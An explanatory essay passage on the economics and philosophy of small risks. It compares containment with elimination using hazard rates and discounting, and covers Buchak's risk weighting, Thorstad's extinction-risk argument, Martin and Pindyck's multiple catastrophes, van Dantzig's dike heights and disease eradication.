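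The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about losses in 1992 shows how large this distortion can be. A 1 per cent chance of loss counts as about 4 per cent, while a cut from 50 to 49 per cent counts as only about 0.6 of a percentage point. In the running example, the chance of failure counts as about 0.0084 instead of 0.001. If we leave aside the rest of prospect theory, a year of containment then scores about 8.9 instead of 1.5, and elimination still scores 100. The exaggeration grows as p shrinks, reaching a factor of about 72 when p is one in a million, but removal is then worth only 0.07.

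The first version of prospect theory could recommend a dominated option, because it weighted the probability of each outcome separately. In 1982 the Australian economist John Quiggin published a repair, now called *rank-dependent utility*. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and applies the weights to the chance of doing at least that well. With only two outcomes, an option's value is

u(bad) + r(1 − p) × [u(good) − u(bad)],

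where p is the chance of the bad outcome and r turns the chance of the good one into a weight. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility.

Economists mostly use the formula to describe behaviour. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people may follow it too, and calls her version *risk-weighted expected utility*. On her view, a person's utilities (how much they want each outcome) and probabilities (how likely they think each outcome is) don't determine how much a better chance of a good result should compensate for a worse minimum. A gambler who plays thousands of times can rely on averages, but someone who faces a danger once will get only one outcome and may reasonably care more about the worst.

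One of Buchak's standard examples is r(p) = p². Cutting the chance of failure from 1 per cent to zero then counts as 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, about twice as much as cutting it from 50 to 49 per cent, which counts as 0.51² − 0.50² = 0.0101. But cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent counts as 0.0197, almost as much as the step to certainty, so her agent highly values getting near certainty and gives hardly any extra weight to reaching it.

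In the running example, this agent values removal at about 2 for the year instead of 1, and elimination becomes the better choice when p is above about 5 per cent a year instead of just under 10 per cent. Steeper weights would strengthen the case for elimination further. If r(p) is p to the power n, removing a very small risk is worth about n times the expected loss. In the running example, n would have to be about 105 to justify paying 100. An agent with that exponent would value a 99 per cent chance of a prize at only about a third of the prize.

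### The case against extra weight

Buchak's theory conflicts with the *independence axiom*, one of the assumptions from which economists derive expected utility. It says that if two options give the same result with some probability, that shared part should not affect the choice between them. The standard test comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices:

- a sure million, or a 10 per cent chance of five million with an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing;
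- an 11 per cent chance of one million, or a 10 per cent chance of five million.

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. Yet the two choices differ only in what happens in 89 per cent of cases, when people get one million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option they take. In the other 11 per cent, both choices are between a sure million and ten chances in eleven of five million.

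If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning one million has a utility of 1, expected utility theory favours the sure million only when five million has a utility below 1.1, and the gamble in the second choice only when that utility is above 1.1. With the risk function r(p) = p², both preferences make sense if the utility of five million is between 1.21 and 2.99. Buchak defends them by arguing that the shared 89 per cent chance matters in the first choice because it helps guarantee the million. But the same function cannot reproduce Kahneman and Tversky's choices between 3,000 and 4,000, because the ratio of 80 per cent to 100 is the same as that of 20 per cent to 25, and squaring keeps the two ratios equal.

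A more practical objection is that such an agent, unlike an expected-utility maximiser, may not stick to its plans. Suppose Allais's first choice happens in two stages. A draw gives the agent a million with probability 89 per cent, and otherwise lets it choose between a sure million and a 10-in-11 chance of five million. Let a million be worth 1 and five million be worth 1.5. Before the draw, the agent plans to take the sure million if it gets to choose, because that plan scores 1 and the plan to gamble scores about 0.985. Once it has to choose, the gamble scores about 1.24 and the sure million still scores 1, so it changes its mind. Before the draw, it would even pay to give up the option of changing its mind.

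Some philosophers reply that a rational agent can carry out the plan it made. Buchak accepts that her agent may foresee the change of mind and pay to prevent it, and that it may sometimes turn down free information, but she denies that this makes it irrational. The objection seems strong for a guarded danger such as the wreck, because the decision-maker has to keep revisiting the choice as evidence comes in, and someone who would rather not see a free survey is poorly suited to doing that.

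In any case, Buchak's theory does little to justify the Greensboro shoppers' choices. Her weights apply to everything that might happen to a person, so they do not justify paying more for a bottle that leaves the total risk higher. Later experiments also found that people who chose zero risk in one task did not tend to choose it in another, which is hard to reconcile with a stable preference for certainty.

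### Treating small chances as zero

Other rules give no weight to eliminating a risk that is already very small. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, which he estimated to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. He reasoned that such men don't worry about dying before tomorrow, so nobody needs to worry about anything less likely. A few present-day philosophers, including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, defend much lower cut-offs.

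Engineers and planners often use a *chance constraint*, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced in 1959. The planner sets a limit on the probability of failure and picks the cheapest design that stays within it. If the limit is two in a thousand a year, containment in the running example qualifies, because its p is one in a thousand. The planner then chooses it over elimination because it costs 0.5 a year instead of 100. L does not affect the comparison, except perhaps through the choice of limit.

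"Safety first" refers to two rules that lead to different conclusions about removal. In 1952 the British economist A. D. Roy proposed minimising the chance of falling below some disastrous level of wealth. If losing 1,000 is a disaster and spending 100 is not, Roy's rule favours removal for any p above zero. Lester Telser's 1955 version accepts any option whose chance of disaster is below a set limit, then selects the one with the best average outcome. With the limit at two in a thousand, Telser's rule favours containment.

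American food law provides an example of the conflict between requiring zero risk and accepting risk below a threshold. The Delaney Clause of 1958 and a similar provision for colourings barred regulators from approving any additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration tried to allow two such dyes because it estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in nine million for one and one in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court ruled the next year that the law allowed no exception for such small risks.

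It is sensible to ignore a risk of one in 19 billion, and under the one-year rule we would also ignore it for any ordinary loss. The philosophical case for a cut-off comes from losses that are infinite or have no upper limit, because rounding p down to zero stops them from justifying unlimited spending. Capping L does the same, but then all disasters above the cap count as equally bad.

A worse problem with rounding down is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the risk. In the running example, p is one in a thousand a year, ten times Buffon's limit. But the chance of failure in any one month is about one in 12,000, which is below the limit. A decision-maker who must take the danger seriously when reviewing it once a year could therefore ignore it every time by reviewing it monthly instead.

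The same thing happens with dangers that exist at the same time. Suppose a country has 10,000 independent sources, each with a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a loss this year. Someone who applies Buffon's limit to each source will spend nothing to remove any of them, yet the chance that at least one fails is about 39 per cent. With L at £1,000 million, each source has an expected loss of £50,000. Under this rule, the owner of a large danger could have it ignored by dividing it into small enough parts.

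The natural fix is to apply the limit to the total risk. Aircraft designers do roughly this. Certification guidance sets a target of no more than one catastrophic accident caused by an airliner's system failures in ten million flight hours. It assumes about a hundred ways such an accident could happen and allows each a probability of one in a billion per hour. This prevents the splitting trick as long as the count of a hundred is about right. If there were two hundred, the total risk could be twice the target with every part still within its limit.

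Even with a limit on the total, the value of removing a source depends oddly on how many others there are. Suppose the limit is 0.002 a year and there are two sources, each with a failure probability of 0.0009. Their total is about 0.0018, so removing either one is worth nothing under this rule. If a third source of the same size appears, the total rises to about 0.0027, and one source must be removed whatever the cost. After that, removing either of the others is again worth nothing. Under the one-year rule, with L at 1,000, removing any of the three would have been worth about 0.9 throughout, plus the saving on its monitoring.

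## How small risks add up over time and alongside other dangers

Reviewing a danger every month instead of every year doesn't reduce the risk, which still accumulates from month to month and from year to year. If the chance of failure in the running example stays at one in a thousand a year, the chance of getting through n years without a failure is 0.999 to the power of n. That is about 90 per cent for 100 years, 37 per cent for 1,000 years and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000 years.

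The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, illustrates how small risks add up with a game of Russian roulette played once a day with a 600-chambered gun. The player has about a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month and can expect to last around 600 days. With more chambers, the player would last longer but would still eventually die. In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman applies the same reasoning to a third world war. A risk of one in 500 a year adds up to nearly one in six over the 80-year life expectancy of a child born today.

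These calculations use a *hazard rate*, λ, which is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If λ is constant, a source that has been safe for a century is as dangerous as it was on the first day, and the chance of no failure by time t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If λ varies, we add up λ over the period, and the chance of no failure is e raised to minus that total. When the risk is small and λ is measured per year, λ nearly equals p, the chance of failure in a year.

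### What containment costs in the long run

The one-year rule compares K with the cost of one year's containment, but removal also protects every later year. It is fairer to compare K with C, the *cost of containment*, which is the expected present value of all future monitoring costs and losses. C depends on the *discount rate*, ρ, the yearly rate at which future costs count for less than present ones. At 3 per cent, a cost of 100 a year from now counts as about 97 today.

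Suppose that m and λ never change, and that a failure ends the matter, as a mass explosion of the bombs in the *Richard Montgomery* would. Over a short time dt, the decision-maker pays m × dt for monitoring and expects to lose λL × dt. If nothing goes wrong, the decision-maker is back at the start and faces the same C. This remaining cost counts for less by a fraction ρ × dt because of discounting, and by a further λ × dt because there may have been a failure. So

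C = (m + λL) × dt + (1 − ρ × dt − λ × dt) × C,

and solving for C gives

C = (m + λL)/(ρ + λ).

The decision-maker should eliminate the source if K is less than C. Economists applied the same test to the choice between invading Iraq and containing it. In the running example, m + λL is 1.5 and λ is 0.001, so whether to eliminate the source depends on ρ.

| Discount rate | C | Cheaper option if K = 100 |
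|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48 | Containment |
| 1.4% | 100 | Neither |
| 0.1% | 750 | Elimination |
| Zero | 1,500 | Elimination |

Even if two decision-makers agree on every fact about the danger, the impatient one keeps monitoring it and the patient one pays for removal. As the discount rate ρ falls to zero, C tends to L + m/λ, which here is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. Someone who doesn't discount counts the full loss, because failure will eventually happen, plus the monitoring costs for the 1,000 years before failure, on average.

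Monitoring accounts for much of what a patient decision-maker pays for containment. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, paying 0.5 a year for ever has a present value of 500, so removing the source for 100 would be worthwhile even if the guards were perfect. If monitoring were free, C would be about 32 at a discount rate of 3 per cent and 500 at 0.1 per cent.

Suppose monitoring is free and λ is only one in a million. C is then about 1 at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, but it is still 1,000 without discounting, because λ cancels out of λL/λ. The case without discounting is the closest cost-benefit reasoning comes to the claim that a source should be removed however small its risk. That claim holds only if the discount rate is exactly zero, the hazard never falls, and no other danger might strike first.

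Few decision-makers use a discount rate of zero. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that economists commonly discount harms such as those from climate change at several per cent a year. Many philosophers think it is wrong to count a harm for less merely because it comes later. A less controversial reason to discount is that nobody may be around to suffer the harm. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent a year, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad's work. The patient decision-maker in the table discounts at the same rate.

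Discounting matters less for a danger that may strike at any time than for one with a fixed date. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a loss of 1,000 that is certain to occur in exactly 1,000 years has a present value of almost zero. If the same loss instead has a hazard of 0.001 a year, the average wait is still 1,000 years, but the present value is about 32, nearly all of it from the chance of a failure in the next century.

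### Stable containment

The yearly risk of nuclear war can stay above zero forever without making war inevitable, provided it falls fast enough. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) cites the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who in 1960 called nuclear war within ten years "a mathematical certainty". It also cites an argument for abolishing nuclear weapons: even if we halved the risk every year, it would never reach zero. But if the risk is 1 per cent this year and halves every year, the risks of all years add up to only 2 per cent. The essay also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, that a risk that starts at 1 per cent and falls by a fifth each year adds up to 5 per cent for all time.

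Containment is *stable* if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total and failure is not certain in any one year. The chance of never failing is then above zero. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) calls a series of yearly chances with this property "survivable". Containment with a constant hazard is not stable, however low the hazard is, because the total grows without limit.

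Suppose the hazard in the running example starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by 2 per cent of its current level each year. The hazards over all future years add up to 0.001/0.02 = 0.05, so the chance of never failing is about 95 per cent. The entire future is only as dangerous as 50 years at the starting level, by a measure Eubanks calls "years at risk".

The yearly hazard has to fall fast enough for its sum over all years to stay bounded. If it is 0.1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit. If it instead falls with the square of the year, to a quarter in the second year and a ninth in the third, the sum never exceeds about 0.16 per cent. This distinction can matter more in theory than in practice, because even in the first case the sum after a million years is only about 1.4 per cent.

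Stable containment isn't necessarily safe either. Eubanks imagines an archive on hard drives, each of which has an even chance of failing in any year. The owner starts with one copy, adds another each year and replaces any that fail, so the data disappears only if every copy fails in the same year. The chance of that is 1/2 in the first year and halves each year after that. These yearly risks add up to a finite total, but the data has only about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

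The example assumes that the drives fail independently, but a single fire could destroy every copy kept in the same building. Eubanks shows that any constant chance of a common disaster, such as a comet hitting the planet, brings the chance of lasting for ever back to zero. Over a limited period, the effect depends on how large this constant chance is. If the hazard in the running example falls by 2 per cent a year towards a floor of one in 100,000 instead of towards zero, the chance of no failure is about 94 per cent over 1,000 years and about 35 per cent over 100,000.

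Hazards can fall because people learn from close calls. The Strategist objects to comparing nuclear war to a series of coin flips, because what happens in one year can change the odds in the next. The risk was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so high in 1962. This is good reason to doubt that the hazard is constant, but it doesn't show that the hazard falls fast enough, or keeps falling once memories fade.

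Hellman doubted that even abolishing nuclear weapons would be enough. People would still know how to build them, and in a war they would be under great pressure to do so. If he is right, destroying every warhead would contain the risk without removing it, and someone would still have to watch for new ones.

Stability limits the expected loss but not the cost of monitoring. With the hazard falling by 2 per cent a year and a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, C in the running example drops from 750 to about 523. Losses account for only about 46 of this. Monitoring accounts for the other 477, which is more than before because failure is now less likely to end the monitoring. Elimination at 100 is still much cheaper. If the yearly cost of monitoring also fell by 2 per cent a year, C would be about 70, and containment would be the better choice. With no discounting, C would still be only about 73,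 so even a perfectly patient decision-maker can prefer containment to elimination, provided that both the risk and the cost of monitoring keep falling.

### When the hazard is uncertain

Decision-makers rarely know the hazard rate, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than their average estimate suggests. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year was at least ten times too high. If we think 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 per cent. Averaging the two rates first would give about 0.4 per cent. Almost all of the 18 per cent comes from the possibility that the lower rate is right.

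Each safe year is also a little evidence for the lower rate, so a decision-maker's estimate of the hazard should fall over time even if the hazard itself is constant. Some dangers may not even exist. The bombs in a wreck, for example, might have become harmless decades ago. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that they will never explode, however long we wait. The economist Talbot Page, whom the critique quotes, wrote of such cases that "there is only one 'trial.'" The chance that the bombs still work is not a new, independent risk each year.

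To choose between removal and containment, the decision-maker should calculate C for each possible hazard rate and then average the results. With free monitoring and a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, C is 500 at the higher hazard rate and about 91 at the lower one, which average about 295. Calculating C from the average hazard rate instead would give 355 and overstate the case for removal.

### Other dangers in the background

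A source under guard is seldom the only danger. Let μ be the *background hazard*, meaning the yearly chance that something else destroys everything the decision-maker wants to protect. After that, there would be nothing left to guard and nothing left to lose, so μ has the same effect as extra discounting:

C = (m + λL)/(ρ + μ + λ).

With ρ at 0.1 per cent, a background hazard μ of 1 per cent a year cuts C in the running example from 750 to 125. If μ is above 1.3 per cent, C is below 100 and even the patient decision-maker should choose containment. For example, a town that expects to lose its land to the sea within a few decades has little reason to pay to remove offshore bombs.

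This calculation keeps L fixed. If the loss is the decision-maker's entire future, a background hazard also makes L smaller, because that future would probably have been short anyway. Suppose the future is worth 1 a year for as long as it lasts. With ρ at 0.1 per cent and no background hazard, L is 1,000, as in the running example. Adding a background hazard μ of 1 per cent reduces L to about 91 and C to about 49.

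Removing a fatal danger is therefore worth most when few others are left. In this example, leaving out monitoring costs, removing the source adds about 8 to the value of the future if the background hazard stays at 1 per cent, and 500 if the background hazard has already been removed. In a game of roulette that goes on for ever, removing the last bullet matters most, whereas in Zeckhauser's single round every bullet affected the chance of survival equally. This partly supports the feeling that reaching zero is special, but only for someone who can remove every danger.

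### Thorstad's argument about extinction

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that a high risk of human extinction this century undermines the claim that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable. Many philosophers believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is this valuable, because the future could be so long and good. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

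Its Simple Model, which comes from Ord, assumes that every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r,

which is 4v if r is 20 per cent and 999v if r is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose each century is worth v and carries a risk r, and an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it, so the action is worth fr × v/r = fv. This doesn't depend on r, because a higher risk gives the action more to prevent but also shortens the expected future. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century. Halving it is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent.

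Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when r is 20 per cent and 50v when r is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of the number, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. A 10 per cent cut in the risk of every century, for ever, is worth five-ninths of v when r is 20 per cent, and a 90 per cent cut is worth 45v. Under all these assumptions, the higher we think the risk is, the less a given percentage cut is worth.

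Permanently removing all risk would have infinite value in the Simple Model, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it. Permanently removing one source is more realistic, and its value depends on how much risk remains from the others. If the total risk is 20 per cent a century and one source accounts for five percentage points, removing that source raises the value of the future from 4v to about 5.7v. If the other sources add up to only 0.1 per cent a century, removing the same source raises it from about 19v to 999v.

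An online *Summary* of a later paper by Thorstad applies the argument to longer periods. Even lowering the chance of extinction over the next billion years by one in a hundred million requires humanity to end up with at least that much chance of surviving the billion years. The risk per century would then have to be no more than about two in a million, around 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many advocates accept. The later paper also criticises a well-known estimate of the benefits of preventing biological catastrophes for leaving out every other cause of extinction.

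### Whether the danger will pass

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves and either perish or pass safely through a "time of perils". If humanity is in such a period, reducing the risk now also makes humanity more likely to reach the safe centuries afterwards. The table, from *High risk, low reward*, gives the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk when r is 20 per cent until the perils end.

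| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

Reducing risk now is very valuable only if the dangerous period ends soon and the risk afterwards is extremely low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die before the year is over, so the money is better spent on enjoying the time that remains.

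Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting the time of perils to be short are weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained in detail how this would reduce the risk by as large a factor as required. Others hope that settling space will protect us. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk for the century at only one in ten thousand.

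Economics offers a stronger reason. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes that new technology always raises the hazard directly, but that society can lower it by giving up some consumption. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so they spend a larger share on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls. If the benefit of extra consumption declines steeply enough, the total hazard is finite, and the danger becomes stable in the sense defined above.

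Thorstad had criticised an earlier version of this argument for treating consumption, rather than technology, as the source of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model avoids this problem, and it does make technology the source. His other main objection still applies, because the model assumes that society chooses its safety spending optimally, whereas countries tend to leave protecting the world to one another. Safety research can also create dangers, since a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could be used to push them towards it.

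Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only disasters that humans cause. They cite an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. If that risk stayed constant, extinction would eventually be certain, but even at the upper limit the risk over 10,000 years is only about 1 per cent.

Their model also shows that stopping technological progress today wouldn't make us safe, because the hazard would stay at its current level and eventually cause a catastrophe. In a version released a year later, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero if some risky technology already exists.

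Other critics object to treating every risk as one that recurs each century. *Extinction risk and longtermism* separates continuing dangers, such as asteroid strikes, from transitions, such as the arrival of AI that surpasses humans, which may stop being dangerous once we have come through them. It also argues that we could reasonably put the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. When a commenter asked why 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement.

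The value of the 10 per cent cut depends heavily on how probable we think the best case in the table is, where the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent. If we give that case a 5 per cent probability and otherwise accept the Simple Model, the cut is worth about 8v, but it is worth only about 0.9v if the probability is 0.5 per cent. Thorstad is right that high risk doesn't by itself make risk reduction more valuable, but a small chance of lasting safety can outweigh everything else in the calculation, and nobody has a good way to estimate that chance.

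The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also rejects Thorstad's conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). Another reply is that a very advanced society might create enormous value in a short time, so even a brief future could be worth protecting. This replaces an assumption about how long the future will last with one about how good it will be.

### Catastrophes that people survive

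A background danger has the opposite effect if people live through it. They will be poorer afterwards, so a further loss will hurt them more and they should pay more to prevent it. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, studied this effect in a society that faces several such dangers at once and found that removing each one alone can pass a cost-benefit test even when removing all of them does not.

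In the simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly strike at a known future date, and each will cut consumption in half. Society can avert either one by giving up a fixed share of its consumption now and at that date. Welfare in each period is −1/c, where c is consumption, so losses hurt more as people get poorer. Consumption starts at 1, and there is no discounting.

If society does nothing, consumption falls to a quarter and total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. If it could avert one catastrophe for free, consumption would fall only to a half and welfare would be −1 − 2 = −3. Society would therefore give up as much as 40 per cent of its consumption to avert one catastrophe, since that would lower welfare to −3/0.6 = −5, the same as doing nothing. If the other catastrophe didn't exist, it would give up at most 33 per cent.

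Suppose the price is 35 per cent of consumption for each catastrophe. Each is worth averting on its own, since society would give up as much as 40 per cent to avert it. Averting one gives a welfare of −3/0.65, or about −4.62. Averting both leaves society with 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 per cent of its consumption, and gives a welfare of about −4.73, which is better than doing nothing but worse than averting only one. After paying to avert the first, society is poorer and would give up at most 33 per cent of what remains to avert the second.

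Martin and Pindyck then let catastrophes arrive at random, each with its own constant hazard, and derive a general rule: benefits add, but costs multiply. For each catastrophe i, let b_i be the benefit of averting it and k_i the cost, both measured as proportional changes in utility. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the b_i)/(the product of the (1 + k_i)).

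If society is already going to avert catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if b₂/k₂ is greater than 1 + b₁. If catastrophe 2 were considered alone, b₂/k₂ would only need to be greater than 1.

Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also give the wrong answer. In one example, catastrophe A has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while B and C each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

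| Catastrophes averted | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| A | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

If society can avert only one of the three, A is the best choice, but the best policy overall is to avert the other two and not A.

The ordinary test still works when the projects are few and small compared with the economy. A government deciding whether to clear one shipwreck need not consider every other danger. But many small projects can add up to a large one. Suppose society would pay 2 per cent of its consumption to avert each of many identical catastrophes, and averting each one costs 1.5 per cent. With the same −1/c welfare function, it should avert only about 17. Greater aversion to risk lowers the number further. The ordinary test also works for large projects if utility is logarithmic, because the effects on benefits and costs then cancel.

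Martin and Pindyck illustrated the rule with rough estimates for seven catastrophes: a global epidemic, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting each one passed the ordinary test. With moderate risk aversion, the best policy was to avert all of them except climate change and earthquakes. With high risk aversion, the best policy did avert climate change, because the assumed climate catastrophe was rare but very severe, and left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They describe the inputs as speculative, so the example is a poor guide to which dangers governments should tackle.

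The result also depends on how we measure costs. Martin and Pindyck treat each project as a permanent tax on the level of consumption. If catastrophes and their prevention both changed the growth rate of consumption instead, society could judge each project separately, but Martin and Pindyck consider that assumption much less reasonable.

Martin and Pindyck's model also covers partial reductions, and the final step to zero has no special value in it. With the −1/c welfare function, a society that would give up 40 per cent of its consumption to eliminate a catastrophe would give up 25 per cent to halve its probability. It would then give up only 20 per cent of what was left to remove the other half. Costs can still make complete removal the best choice. Martin and Pindyck find that if two partial reductions together cost the same as one reduction of their combined size, society should almost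 always partially reduce the risk of at most one catastrophe, avert some of the others completely and do nothing about the rest.

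## What removal costs, saves and destroys

Whether complete removal is worth its cost depends on how quickly the cost rises as the danger shrinks, which varies greatly from one danger to another. Raising a dike makes a flood less likely, but no dike is high enough to rule one out, so the removal cost K, which the running example fixed at 100, is effectively infinite. For a disease, K may be well worth paying, because vaccination can eradicate the disease and people can then stop vaccinating.

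### How high to build a dike

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke the Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed a commission to prevent another such disaster, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out a method for deciding how high the dikes should be. Engineers had traditionally built them to withstand the highest flood on record. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), van Dantzig instead used decades of tide measurements at the Hook of Holland. These suggested that the yearly chance of the sea exceeding a given level halves with every 21 to 25 centimetres added to that level, and they showed no sign of a maximum. The sea could therefore top a dike of any height, and van Dantzig conceded that "flood prevention" in his title was somewhat misleading.

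His simplest calculation weighs the cost of raising the dikes against the floods that would still happen. It needs five quantities, given here in nearly the same notation as TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example*:

- P is the chance of a flood in a year.
- D is the damage a flood would do.
- I′ is the cost of raising the dikes by one more metre.
- B is the extra height, in metres, that divides P by e, or about 2.7.
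- r′ is the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth, because a later flood would strike a richer country and destroy more.

P and D correspond to p and L in the running example. A flood does not end the matter as an explosion of the wreck would, since the Dutch repair the dikes and face the same risk the next year. The expected loss is therefore PD every year, with a present value of PD/r′. Raising the dikes by a further small height x costs I′x. It also lowers P by a fraction x/B, which saves (x/B) × PD/r′. The dikes have reached their best height when these two amounts are equal, and solving for P gives

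best P = I′Br′/D.

This is always above zero, unless raising dikes costs nothing, wealth grows as fast as the interest rate, or the damage is infinite.

For South Holland, the commission put I′ at 40.1 million guilders a metre, B at 0.33 metres, r′ at 1.5 per cent and D at 24.2 billion guilders. The best P is then about one in 125,000 a year, which requires dikes of 5.83 metres instead of the existing 3.25. Halving P always means raising the dikes by about 23 centimetres, at a cost of about 9 million guilders, but each halving saves only half as much as the one before. The halving from one in 62,500 to one in 125,000 is the last worthwhile one, because it saves about 13 million guilders and the next would save only about 6.5 million.

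After spending about 213 million guilders on higher dikes, the Dutch would still face expected flood losses with a present value of about 13 million. They could have eliminated these losses only by abandoning the land, which would have meant giving up most of what they wanted to protect.

Van Dantzig knew that D, his figure for the loss from a flood, left out a great deal. He thought officials, not scientists, should choose a factor to multiply it by, to account for deaths and the disorder that follows a flood. He also warned that the loss would jump if a flood was so large that the country lacked the means to reclaim the land. These corrections have a limited effect on the best dike height because it depends on the logarithm of D. Doubling D adds 23 centimetres, and multiplying it by a hundred adds about a metre and a half. The logarithm also limits the effect of bad data. When van Dantzig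 combined the most pessimistic reasonable value of every quantity, he got 6.73 metres, and he judged that roughly 6 metres would be safe enough.

The government later chose a weaker standard, which required South Holland's dikes to withstand water levels with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in a year. Engineers expected the chance of a flood to be lower still. According to TU Delft's account, they were wrong because the calculation covered only water coming over the top, and dikes also fail when the soil in or under them gives way. Some river dikes designed for a one-in-1,250 flood turned out to have about a one-in-100 chance of failing each year. Since 2017, Dutch standards have limited the chance of flooding itself.

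Economists have also corrected van Dantzig's treatment of growth. His solution returns the flood probability P to the same level after each round of construction. According to *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), by the Dutch government's economic policy institute, CPB, P should keep falling, though never to zero, as the country behind the dikes gets richer, so that the expected yearly loss stays within fixed bounds.

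### Why nearly eradicating a disease is a poor policy

Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal disease eradication*, asked how much vaccination is best against a disease that a campaign could eradicate. They found that the best policy is either to eradicate the disease or to vaccinate at a low rate, and never to vaccinate at a high rate indefinitely.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each case would infect five other people if nobody were immune. Once four in five people are immune, each case infects only one other person on average, and if immunity rises any further, the disease dies out. Health workers can therefore eliminate the disease without reaching everyone, as long as they vaccinate somewhat more than 80 per cent of children everywhere and for long enough.

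Suppose also that there are a million births a year and that each case costs $100. In the standard model of a disease that is always present, yearly cases settle at 800,000 (80 per cent of births) minus the number of children vaccinated each year, so each vaccination prevents one case. The cost of vaccinating a child rises steadily with coverage, from almost nothing for the easiest to reach to $200 for the last. The table gives the yearly costs in millions of dollars.

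| Share of children vaccinated | Vaccination | Cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 25% | 6 | 55 | 61 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 75% | 56 | 5 | 61 |
| 80% | 64 | 0 | 64 |

Going by yearly cost alone, the best policy is to vaccinate half the children and accept 300,000 cases. But once the disease is eradicated worldwide, vaccination can stop and the cost falls to zero. Permanent control at $55 million a year has a present value of about $1,800 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent. An eradication campaign that vaccinates 85 per cent of children costs $72 million a year. If we ignore the cases during the campaign, it is cheaper than permanent control as long as it takes less than about 48 years.

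Now suppose that cases are more expensive, so that the best yearly coverage is 79 per cent. Vaccination then costs $62 million a year for ever, although slightly more effort for a limited time would bring that cost to zero. The closer permanent control is to the threshold, the less extra effort it takes to remove the disease, but removal still saves the whole yearly bill. High permanent control is therefore never best, though modest control can be if the decision-maker is impatient or the last children are extremely expensive to reach.

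Barrett and Hoel also describe special conditions under which even modest control is ruled out, leaving only no vaccination or eradication. In the simplified version, this happens if every vaccination costs the same. If that cost is below $100, every vaccination up to the threshold is worthwhile. If it is above $100, no vaccination is worthwhile just for the case it prevents, but eradication may still be worthwhile because it ends the spending.

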